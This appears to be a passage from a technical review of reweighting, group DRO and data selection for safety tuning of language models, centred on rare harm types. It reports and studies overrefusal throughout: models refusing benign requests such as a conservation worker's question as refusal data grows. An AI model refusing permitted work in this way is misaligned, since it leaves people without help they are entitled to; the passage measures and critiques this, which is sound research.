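Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define each group by a label and another attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset has two labels, waterbird and landbird, and two backgrounds, water and land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures combine a waterbird with a land background, so a network can do well on average by judging the bird from the scenery. They also used MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence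 follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and few of the sentences that do follow contain them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Small groups upweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

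Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Upweighting small groups worked nearly as well as group DRO on images, but on text it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because training favored the rare group at the expense of others.

The MultiNLI problem resembles overrefusal. A model that has learned to associate "never" with contradiction will misjudge a sentence that contains the word but doesn't contradict anything, much as a model that associates "kill" with harm may refuse a question about killing a Python process.

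### Why reweighting can wear off

Large networks can often fit every training example, and then class weights may stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had an effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models chose the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

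A little algebra explains why. Once a model classifies an example correctly with a large margin $m$, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

so the weight has the same effect as asking for a margin wider by $\ln w$. For a weight of 20.4, that is about 3. Early in training, when margins are small, an extra 3 can move the boundary a long way. But a network that already fits its data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and once margins reach the hundreds an extra 3 hardly matters. For simple linear networks, mathematicians had already proved that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's finding along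 the same lines.

Anything that stops the margins from growing can therefore preserve the effect of the loss weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored some of this effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the final predictions, and reweighting the loss did not undo that change. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem with group DRO. On CelebA with standard regularisation, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, because both models fitted the training data almost perfectly. With a much stronger L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%.

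Later work has mostly confirmed these findings, though L2 regularisation now looks less dependable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on CIFAR-10, found that weights had an effect early in training on a balanced dataset, but that L2 regularisation did not restore this effect when the classes were imbalanced. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights when a developer retrains only the last layer and that layer is too small to fit every example. It also cites earlier findings that weights affect large models less than small ones, and that changing the margins can work where changing the weights does not.

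Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what weights do before their effect fades. In a simplified network, learning to tell rare classes apart takes longer than learning to tell common ones apart, by a factor that grows with the square root of the imbalance. At 100 to 1, it takes ten times as long. Weighting each class inversely to the square root of its size removes the delay, but training ends with the same scores on the training data with or without weights. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a real network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Ordinary training separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

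Safety tuning probably stops before the effect of the weights wears off. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Weights should therefore change refusal rates when training lasts only a few passes. The size of the change will depend on when training stops, so a weight chosen for one training run is hard to reuse in another.

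### A harm type is a subgroup, not a label

In iNaturalist, each species is a separate label, so a network that mistakes a rare sparrow for a common one has made an error. A chat model that mistakes a wildlife trafficking request for fraud will still refuse it, because the model chooses between refusing and answering, and both are subgroups of the requests to refuse. In this respect, 5,000 fraud refusals do not crowd out 50 wildlife refusals in the way that photographs of a common sparrow can crowd out those of a rare one. The push to answer wildlife requests comes from training examples with answers, and the fraud refusals may even help the model refuse, as the hold-out experiments suggest.

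Applying logit adjustment to the two labels would therefore fail to target the topics that need more refusals. If refusals make up 10% of the training data and $\tau = 1$, the adjustment multiplies the odds of refusal (the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering) by nine on every topic. The odds rise by the same factor for fraud, where no increase is needed, as for wildlife. A benign prompt on any subject that the model used to refuse 5% of the time would be refused 32% of the time.

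Using the label frequencies within each topic could be even worse. If the training data has 50 wildlife refusals and 10 answered harmless wildlife questions, wildlife is a rare topic, but refusal is the common label within it. Logit adjustment would then divide the odds of refusal by five, making the model more willing to help smugglers.

Reweighting and LDAM can treat each harm type separately, but the developer must decide how to treat the benign examples. If the extra weight or margin applies only to refusals, the model learns a stronger preference for refusing anything that resembles a wildlife request. Group DRO has the same flaw if the groups are harm types and contain only refusals. Sagawa and colleagues' design suggests a better choice, with one group for each combination of topic and correct response. Harmless wildlife questions would then form their own group, and training would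 give them more weight if the model began to refuse them.

### What the extra weight costs

Consider all the training prompts on wildlife that look to the model like some prompt $x$. Let $a$ be the total weight of those with refusals and $b$ the total weight of those with answers. If the model refuses with probability $p$, its loss on them is

$$-a \log p - b \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = a/(a+b)$. The odds of refusal are then $a/b$. If the developer multiplies the weight of wildlife refusals by $w$ and leaves the benign examples at 1, the odds become $wa/b$.

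Bayes' rule separates what the weight changes from what it leaves alone. Within the wildlife topic,

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{P(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{refuse})}{P(x \mid \text{answer})} \times \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})}.$$

The first ratio on the right measures how much more typical the prompt is of harmful wildlife requests than of harmless ones. The weight leaves this ratio unchanged and multiplies the second by $w$, as if harmful wildlife requests had become $w$ times as common. The odds of refusal therefore rise by a factor of $w$ whether a smuggler or a conservation worker is asking.

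Suppose that the model refuses a benign neighbour, such as the conservation worker's question about an advert for a shark jaw, 5% of the time. The odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplied by 20.4, they become 1.07, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 52%. The table gives the results for other starting points and for two other weights, 10 (inverse square root of frequency) and 100 (inverse frequency):

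| Probability of refusal before reweighting | Weight 10 | Weight 20.4 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 52% | 84% |
| 60% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The bottom row matches the harmful wildlife requests in the running example, 60% of which the model originally refused. A weight of 20.4 cuts unsafe compliance from 40% to 3%, but a benign neighbour that the model used to answer 95% of the time now gets an answer only about half the time. Raising the weight to 100 prevents another two or three unsafe answers per hundred harmful requests but adds 32 false refusals per hundred such neighbours.

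These figures apply to single prompts, and an average false refusal rate can behave differently. If the model refuses each benign neighbour 5% of the time, the average rises from 5% to 52%. If it always refuses one neighbour in 20 and has a near-zero probability of refusing the rest, the average stays at 5%. To predict the increase in false refusals, a developer therefore needs the model's probability of refusal on each prompt as well as the overall rate. A model that always chooses the more probable of refusing and answering would refuse any wildlife prompt whose original probability of refusal was above 4.7%, because the weight moves the threshold from one half to $1/(1+20.4)$.

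Giving the benign neighbours the same weight of 20.4 cancels the change, because the odds are multiplied and divided by the same number. The refusal probability returns to 5% for the neighbour, but in this simple account it also returns to 60% for the harmful requests. Weights can only reduce one error by increasing the other, so to reduce both, the model has to get better at telling harmful wildlife requests from harmless ones. In the formula, this means a more accurate first ratio. More varied refusals and more benign neighbours with answers could both help. Equal weights on the two groups may also help in practice by making the model learn the distinction earlier in training, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment.

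For a language model, the calculation applies best to the first few tokens of the response, where a refusal and an answer diverge. Some training setups average the loss over the tokens of each response instead of summing it. The opening of a 20-token refusal then counts 15 times as much as the opening of a 300-token answer, so a developer could raise the odds of refusal considerably without choosing any weights.

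### When topics share features

The calculation assumes the model learns separate odds for each topic, so extra weight on wildlife refusals affects only wildlife prompts. Complete separation is unlikely, because the studies of model internals suggest that harm types partly share a refusal mechanism. The calculation also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss without memorising individual prompts.

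At the opposite extreme, the model would be unable to tell wildlife from fraud and would judge every prompt only by how suspicious it sounds. Suppose that the two kinds of refusal example sound equally suspicious. Before reweighting, they have a combined weight of 5,050. Afterwards they have about 6,020, since the 50 wildlife examples now count as about 1,020. The odds of refusal then rise by a factor of only 1.19, but they do so for both topics:

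| | Original | Separate odds | Fully shared odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wildlife request refused | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Benign wildlife neighbour refused | 5% | 52% | 5.9% |
| Benign fraud neighbour refused | 5% | 5% | 5.9% |

If harm types fully share what the model learns about refusal, reweighting causes little overrefusal but also does little to improve refusal of rare harms. Sharing is probably partial in most models, so the effect on a benign prompt will depend on which features it shares with the 50 wildlife refusals. If many of those mention customs and permits, a shopkeeper who asks how to declare a shipment of carpets may get more refusals, while a question about refund scams may be unaffected. Tests for false refusals should therefore include harmless questions about customs and permits for other goods.

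## Trials of rebalancing in safety tuning and guard models

An ideal trial of rebalancing would change only the spread of safety examples across harm types and report both kinds of error for each type. No published trial appears to do this. The closest one compares even sampling with random sampling but reports only averages. Others either balance harm types without training an unbalanced version for comparison or balance something other than harm types.

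### Even and random sampling across harm types

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the safety examples that prevent this most efficiently. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. "Llama 2 7B" probably means the pretrained model, since the paper elsewhere distinguishes Llama 3 from its instruction-tuned version. In that case the experiment measures how a model learns to refuse rather than how it keeps refusing, which makes it better suited to the question of coverage.

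The pool had no harm labels, so the researchers used a language model to sort the examples into harm types based on definitions from BeaverTails. They then drew safety examples either at random or in equal numbers from each type. With 14 types, an equal draw of 150 contains about 11 examples of each, while a random draw of the same size would contain, on average, three from a type that makes up 2% of the pool.

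A reward model scored the answers to 700 harmful BeaverTails prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The researchers also measured the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, which is the share of disguised harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer. In the table, "even, refusals only" is an even draw restricted to refusals of harmful requests:

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, even | Harm score, even, refusals only | Attack success, random | Attack success, even | Attack success, even, refusals only |
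|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 | 9.8% ± 1.0 |
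| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

Without any safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. With 150 examples, sampling evenly lowered it to 1.32 and sampling randomly lowered it to 1.48. The two intervals overlap slightly, but if the runs are independent and the table gives 95% intervals, the difference is 0.16 ± 0.13 for the harm score and 4.0 ± 3.8 percentage points for attack success, so both intervals just exclude zero. At the other six sizes, the interval for the difference excludes zero only for the harm score at 1,000 examples, and only barely. Sampling evenly still gave the lower harm score at every size except 500, where the two methods tied, so its advantage is probably real but small.

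Adding more data had a much larger effect than drawing examples evenly. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the harm score by 0.53. By linear interpolation between those two points, drawing 150 examples evenly lowered the score about as much as adding 30 random ones.

The advantage of even sampling may fade because larger random draws include more examples of rare harm types. A type that makes up 2% of the pool supplies about ten examples in a random draw of 500, nearly as many as in an even draw of 150. But scores were also levelling off at the larger sizes, which left less room for any method to do better.

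An even draw across harm types can also do worse than a random one. In another method, the researchers picked the most typical examples of each type, those closest to the type's average in a numerical representation of meaning. With 100 examples, this gave a harm score of 1.52 (lower is better), well below the score for random sampling. From 350 examples onwards, it did slightly worse than random sampling, scoring 0.60 against 0.57 at 1,000 examples. Typical examples resemble one another, so the draw probably lost variety within each type. The scores are reported without uncertainty intervals, so the small differences at the larger sizes may be noise.

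### The separate effect of clear refusals

Along with refusals of harmful requests, Pham and colleagues' pool contains many other examples: safe answers to harmful instructions, refusals of harmless ones, and ordinary help. When the researchers added 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and the models remained about as helpful.

At 150 examples, restricting the evenly sampled set to clear refusals lowered the harm score from 1.32 to 1.19. This further drop was nearly as large as the one from even sampling itself, but its interval includes zero. The main results also don't include a random sample of clear refusals only, so it is unclear whether even sampling still helps when every example is a clear refusal. Evenly sampled refusals also beat random sampling on four other models, but that comparison changes both the balance across harm types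 and the kind of answer.

False refusals on XSTest rose noticeably as the number of safety examples grew. The paper shows these rates only in a graph, and its discussion compares small sets with large ones, not evenly sampled and randomly sampled sets of the same size, so it is unclear whether even sampling increases false refusals. The researchers recommend small, well-chosen sets, and adding examples does help less as sets grow. Doubling a random sample from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered attack success by only 1.6 percentage points.

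### Averages and the tail gap

Pham and colleagues report no results by harm type, although their BeaverTails test has an average of 50 prompts per type. A drop of 0.16 in an average over 14 equally weighted types is 2.24 points in total. One neglected type might have improved from 3.00 to 0.76 while the others stayed the same, which would be a large success for rebalancing. Or every type might have improved by 0.16, which would leave the gap between head and tail types unchanged. Sampling the types evenly could also have made the head types slightly worse and the tail types much better. A developer with 50 wildlife examples needs to know which of these happened, and the average doesn't show it.

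### Balanced data for guard models

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) balanced harm types and safety labels when they trained a guard model at Ant Group. They began with 1.9 million examples, had a language model relabel them, and kept the 1.12 million that passed their checks. They then cut these to 811,897, aiming for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline. They labelled an example borderline if the relabelling model disagreed with the original label and then gave inconsistent verdicts in three further attempts.

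Liu and colleagues sampled the unsafe examples across nine risk types to limit the largest types and preserve the smallest. This reduced the imbalance, but prejudice and illegal activities remained common and politically sensitive content remained rare.

The paper's ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, don't isolate the effect of balancing because no version of the model was trained on the unbalanced 1.12 million examples. The seven versions differ in whether they learned to label the user's intent, how much written reasoning they trained on, and whether they had extra training on hard cases. Average F1 rose from 85.1 for the simplest version to 87.8 for the final one. The scores are averages over each benchmark, with no breakdown by risk type.

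An ablation by Liu and colleagues tested a kind of resampling by giving the model extra training on examples it had misclassified in all three of its attempts. F1 rose from 70.2 to 81.8 on SORRY-Bench, which contains only harmful prompts, but fell from 93.6 to 86.7 on XSTest and from 72.3 to 66.0 on ToxicChat, which both include many harmless ones. This suggests that the model became more likely to call any prompt unsafe. A later DPO stage, using examples the model got right only some of the time, raised F1 to 84.6 on SORRY-Bench and 92.9 on XSTest. The average over all benchmarks rose in both stages, so the average alone would not have shown the temporary drop on XSTest.

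Other trials balance only the safe and unsafe labels. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for Taiwan trained on data in which 7.2% of examples were unsafe, and compares it with a version trained on balanced labels. By the reweighting calculation, moving from 7.2% to 50% should multiply the odds of an "unsafe" verdict by about 13 on every prompt. As predicted, the balanced version caught slightly more unsafe content but raised more false alarms. It also had lower precision at most levels of recall, so changing its threshold would not have made up the difference.

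Despite this result, label balancing may still help in some cases. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning worked poorly on its imbalanced data, and compares six strategies, including weighted loss, oversampling and focal loss, for each of five classifiers. But these strategies address an overall shortage of harmful examples. They could double the weight of unsafe prompts and still leave a hundred fraud examples for every one about wildlife trafficking.

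### Risks that depend on facts and risks that depend on intent

*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides safety data into three types by what makes a prompt risky. Explicit data contains harmful content, such as a slur or a prohibited political term, without malicious intent. A model has to have learned the term to recognise the problem. Implicit data conveys malicious intent without such content, for example through insults or attempts to lure someone into wrongdoing. Mixed data contains both harmful content and malicious intent.

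These groups cut across harm types, but the experiment comes close to varying the coverage of one kind of risk. The researchers fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000, alongside about 260,000 ordinary examples. Adding explicit examples at first improved safety on both kinds of prompt, but safety on implicit prompts then levelled off while safety on explicit ones kept rising. Adding implicit examples beyond 3,000 also helped little.

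Tan and colleagues conclude that about 13,000 well-chosen examples, 10,000 explicit and 3,000 implicit, can do the work of the 60,000 that a less selective mixture needs. Their main test adds 1,000 mixed examples, for a total of 14,000. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers on three safety tests and an average score on general benchmarks:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, 60,000 examples | Llama 3 8B, 14,000 selected | Qwen2 7B, 60,000 examples | Qwen2 7B, 14,000 selected |
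|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| WildChat | 95.2 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Bal-Safe | 77.6 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 90.8 |
| General ability | 59.8 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 80.4 |

Nearly all the gain in safety is on Bal-Safe, an unreleased set of 10,000 difficult prompts from the researchers' own search app. On the two public sets, the larger mixture did better in three of four comparisons. The training methods also differed. Models trained on the larger mixture of 60,000 examples used ordinary DPO, while those trained on the smaller mixture of 14,000 used a version that concentrates on the most important parts of each answer. Tan and colleagues report that this version beats ordinary DPO on the same 14,000 examples, so the selection of data can't explain all of the gain.

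The general benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and coding. A model could keep its score on them while refusing every request from conservation workers, so the results are weak evidence about false refusals. The paper does illustrate the problem well with the example of a model that confuses acetaminophen, a common painkiller, with acetomorphine, another name for heroin.

Even with the best training method, safety on explicit prompts stayed well below 90%, which Tan and colleagues attribute to gaps in the model's knowledge. Letting the model look up information and check its own answer raised the figure from 72.9% to 90.1%. Similarly, a list of protected species might help a model handle adverts for pet tortoises more than training on hundreds of extra refusals would.

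### Loss weights for rare unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They needed it to find unsafe text in pretraining data, where most documents score 0. During training, they multiplied the loss on every example scoring above 0 by a factor $\lambda$, which they set to 100 for their larger models.

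This weight is very large. The training set combined 30,000 mostly clean web documents with 9,000 toxic texts from other sources. If every web document had scored 0 and every toxic text higher, the weighting would have raised the toxic texts' share of the total weight from 23% to 97%. Maini and colleagues report that $\lambda$ trades recall of unsafe text against overall F1, and that they deliberately favoured recall.

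Their choice makes sense for a filter but is poorly suited to refusal. The researchers can rewrite a harmless page that the filter wrongly flags into a safer form and still train on it, but when a chat model wrongly flags a question, the user gets no answer. Strictness had a drawback even for the filter, since after later fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time on a model pretrained only on text that scored 0, compared with 38.8% on one trained on unfiltered text. The weighting also treats all unsafe text alike, so a rare kind of harm counts no more than a common one.

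Weighting individual types has helped in a related task, classifying sexist posts. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) sorts these posts into categories, some of them rare, such as backhanded compliments. Combining focal loss with weights based on the effective number of examples in each category raised the average F1 over categories by three to five points. A guard model that names the harm type could be trained the same way, but a chat model could not, because it does not predict harm types.

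### Selecting examples by difficulty

A developer can also use the model's own mistakes to choose which examples to train on more. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that resemble them. They sampled 64 answers to each harmful prompt from Llama 3 8B and had three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. They used the share of answers judged harmful as the measure of a prompt's difficulty.

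Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,388 sometimes drew a harmful answer and sometimes a safe one. The researchers trained one model on the hardest half of these and another on a random half, using the model's own safe answers as targets. They then repeated both runs with an equal number of answered lookalikes, which are a form of contrast data. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and the rate of refusal on harmless prompts:

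| Training data | Attack success | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and contrast data | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and contrast data | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on about 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers, without contrast data, was enough to make the model refuse roughly four in five harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised that rate only to 32.4%, so the harmful prompts and their safe answers caused most of the increase.

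With contrast data, choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones prevented 2.8 unsafe answers per hundred attacks but added 19 false refusals per hundred lookalikes. The odds of a safe answer to an attack rose by a factor of about 1.6, and the odds of refusing a lookalike rose by a factor of about 2.2. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the factors were about 2.1 and 1.8. A general shift towards refusal would produce much the same pattern, so there is little sign that the hardest prompts taught either model to tell attacks from lookalikes.

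Gupta and colleagues did not examine which harm types the hard prompts came from, but their method could rebalance data without harm labels. For the 8B model, the hardest half began at a difficulty of about 9%. With a similar cutoff, a wildlife prompt that the developer's model answers 40% of the time would count as hard, while a fraud prompt that it answers 2% of the time would not. However, the method discards prompts that the model always answers harmfully. There were only five here, but a badly covered harm type might have many more.

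### Synthetic data for rare harms

Resampling and reweighting still depend on the rare examples a developer already has, as *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out. New data can add variety. Developers already generate prompts for particular harm types, as *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes for a large language model. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports using GPT-4 to add examples to the smaller of its 51 subcategories, until synthetic text made up about half the training set. The researchers also added safe documents that looked dangerous.

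Refusals are cheap to produce. Pham and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 3,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals for roughly 70 cents. Varied prompts are harder to get, because a language model asked for 500 wildlife trafficking requests may make them all about ivory.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) tests a way to generate synthetic data that fills gaps in existing safety data. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list safety-related features in Qwen3-8B and identified those that no example in the existing data activated. A language model wrote harmful and harmless prompts from the description of each missing feature, and the researchers kept only the prompts that activated it. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features.

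They then fine-tuned the model on several mixtures of safety data, alongside 50,000 ordinary examples:

| Safety data | Attack success | False refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With targeted data, 8,000 examples nearly matched the accuracy of 120,000. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average of the attack success and false refusal rates. The whole improvement over untargeted data came from fewer false refusals, while attack success was slightly higher. The method is intended to extend refusal to rare harms, but there is no evidence in the table that it did. It may have helped mainly by supplying contrast data, since some of the targeted prompts were harmless and had helpful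 answers.

Chance may also explain part of the gain. The false refusal rate was 43.0% with 40,000 real examples and 21.5% with 120,000, a difference that is hard to attribute to the amount of data alone. If single training runs vary that much, the researchers would need several runs of each mixture to confirm the gain. They would also need results for the harms that the new prompts covered.

### Other meanings of balance

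Several methods with "balanced" or "category" in their descriptions are unrelated to harm types. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) balances the two answers in each preference pair. The method estimates how closely the model associates each answer with the prompt, then reduces the influence of the more closely associated answer. This improved safety on StrongREJECT. Because the balancing is within each pair, a dataset containing only prompts about fraud could still be perfectly balanced in this sense.

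The "category-aware" reward in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) distinguishes only harmful from benign prompts. It puts safety first on harmful prompts, and on benign ones it gives a high reward only to answers that are both safe and useful. *Aegis2.0* corrects another imbalance, a shortage of refusals of any kind in its training data. The models that wrote the answers had complied with many harmful requests, so the researchers added 5,200 synthetic refusals and redirections.

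### Remedies still untested on harm types

Researchers have applied group DRO to language models, but with groups other than harm types. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by difficulty. *TPO* (2026) applies a related method to preference training so that models work reliably for different populations of users, and *DARC* (2026) cites several earlier methods that protect minority groups in preference data. The groups in these preference methods are people with different preferences.

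No published trial appears to have used group DRO with harm types as groups in safety tuning. Logit adjustment by harm type, wider margins for rare types, and retraining only a guard model's final layer on type-balanced data also appear untested in this setting. So does adaptive mixing, in which a developer raises the share of whichever harm type the model currently handles worst. The support for all these methods comes from theory and from other classification tasks.

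Testing these remedies in Pham and colleagues' setup would take little compute, because each run fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples. However, the test set would need more than its current 50 prompts per harm type. At that size, a measured unsafe compliance rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%, so a remedy that cut the true rate from 40% to 30% could easily go unnoticed. The test set would also need benign neighbours for every harm type, which neither BeaverTails nor SALAD-Bench supplied in the original experiment.

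## How added refusals spread to benign requests

When a developer adds refusals for one rare harm type, the model may also start to refuse harmless requests, some of them on unrelated subjects. Researchers have measured how false refusals grow with the amount of refusal data, and have proposed three explanations that mostly overlap. They have also tested contrast data as a remedy. This data seems to work best when it closely resembles the harmful examples, but adding it usually makes the model somewhat less safe.

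### False refusals and the amount of refusal data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. The model became less harmful with 100 safety examples and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, it responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Its scores on standard tests of reading and reasoning hardly changed.

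Meta saw a similar pattern in its own models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), false refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with all of that data the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on a set of borderline prompts, some of which contained words such as "bomb". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. Since smaller models need more refusals in training, they may be more prone to overrefusal.

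*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the number of safety examples for Llama-3.1-8B. With 256 plain refusals, the model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, and with 2,048 it answered only 16%. Its compliance with AdvBench's harmful instructions fell much less, from 3% to 1%. Eight times as many refusals multiplied the odds of not answering a safe prompt by about five. The reweighting calculation would predict a factor of eight if the ordinary data stayed the same, so it gets the direction right and the size roughly right.

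Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rise together within a single training run. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe with 1,000 refusals on newer models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then resisted over 90% of harmful prompts but rejected more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful. They also tracked the probability of a stock refusal at each stage of training in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. It reached about 10% in the early and middle stages even for ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

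These experiments all increased safety data in general. They show that refusals spread to benign requests, but not how far refusals for one particular harm type will spread.

### Harmless content as a refusal trigger

A harmful prompt consists mostly of harmless material. If someone asks for help getting ivory carvings through customs without a permit, the mentions of carvings and customs and the wish for help are harmless, but training pairs them with a refusal along with the rest of the prompt. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers and propose that models learn to refuse prompts that contain them.

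To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training prompts and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 that someone had previously altered to stop refusing, giving refusals 20% of the weight in the loss and ordinary answers 80%. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that it refused:

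| Harmless prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rewording the prompts made almost no difference, so the model was reacting more to their subject than to their exact phrasing. Dropping details made refusal less likely, as the trigger theory predicts. But the model still refused nearly half of the most distant versions, which suggests that it had also become stricter in general.

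Part of the decline may be unrelated to the training prompts. A question about obtaining documents from an office sounds more innocent than one about opening a filing cabinet, regardless of a model's training. In a parallel experiment with Llama 2, the refusal rate fell from 22.2% to 3.2% over the same sequence of rewrites even before the new training. Xue and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a correlation in a set of everyday prompts called Koala. The prompts that a trained model refused had internal representations closer to the triggers than the prompts it answered, which is consistent with their explanation.

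### Gradients that pull neighbours towards refusal

The second explanation concerns the training updates. An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise the loss on that example fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so two examples with similar gradients move them in similar directions.

Suppose that $g_H$ is the average gradient of the harmful examples, each paired with a refusal. Take a benign neighbour, such as the conservation worker's question about a shark jaw, and let $g_R$ be its gradient if the target were a refusal and $g_A$ its gradient if the target were a helpful answer. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the answer. After one small training step on the harmful examples, with learning rate $\eta$, this preference for refusal changes by about

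$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_R - g_A)\cdot g_H.$$

If the harmful gradient resembles $g_R$ more than $g_A$, the change is positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse the conservation worker even though no training example included that refusal.

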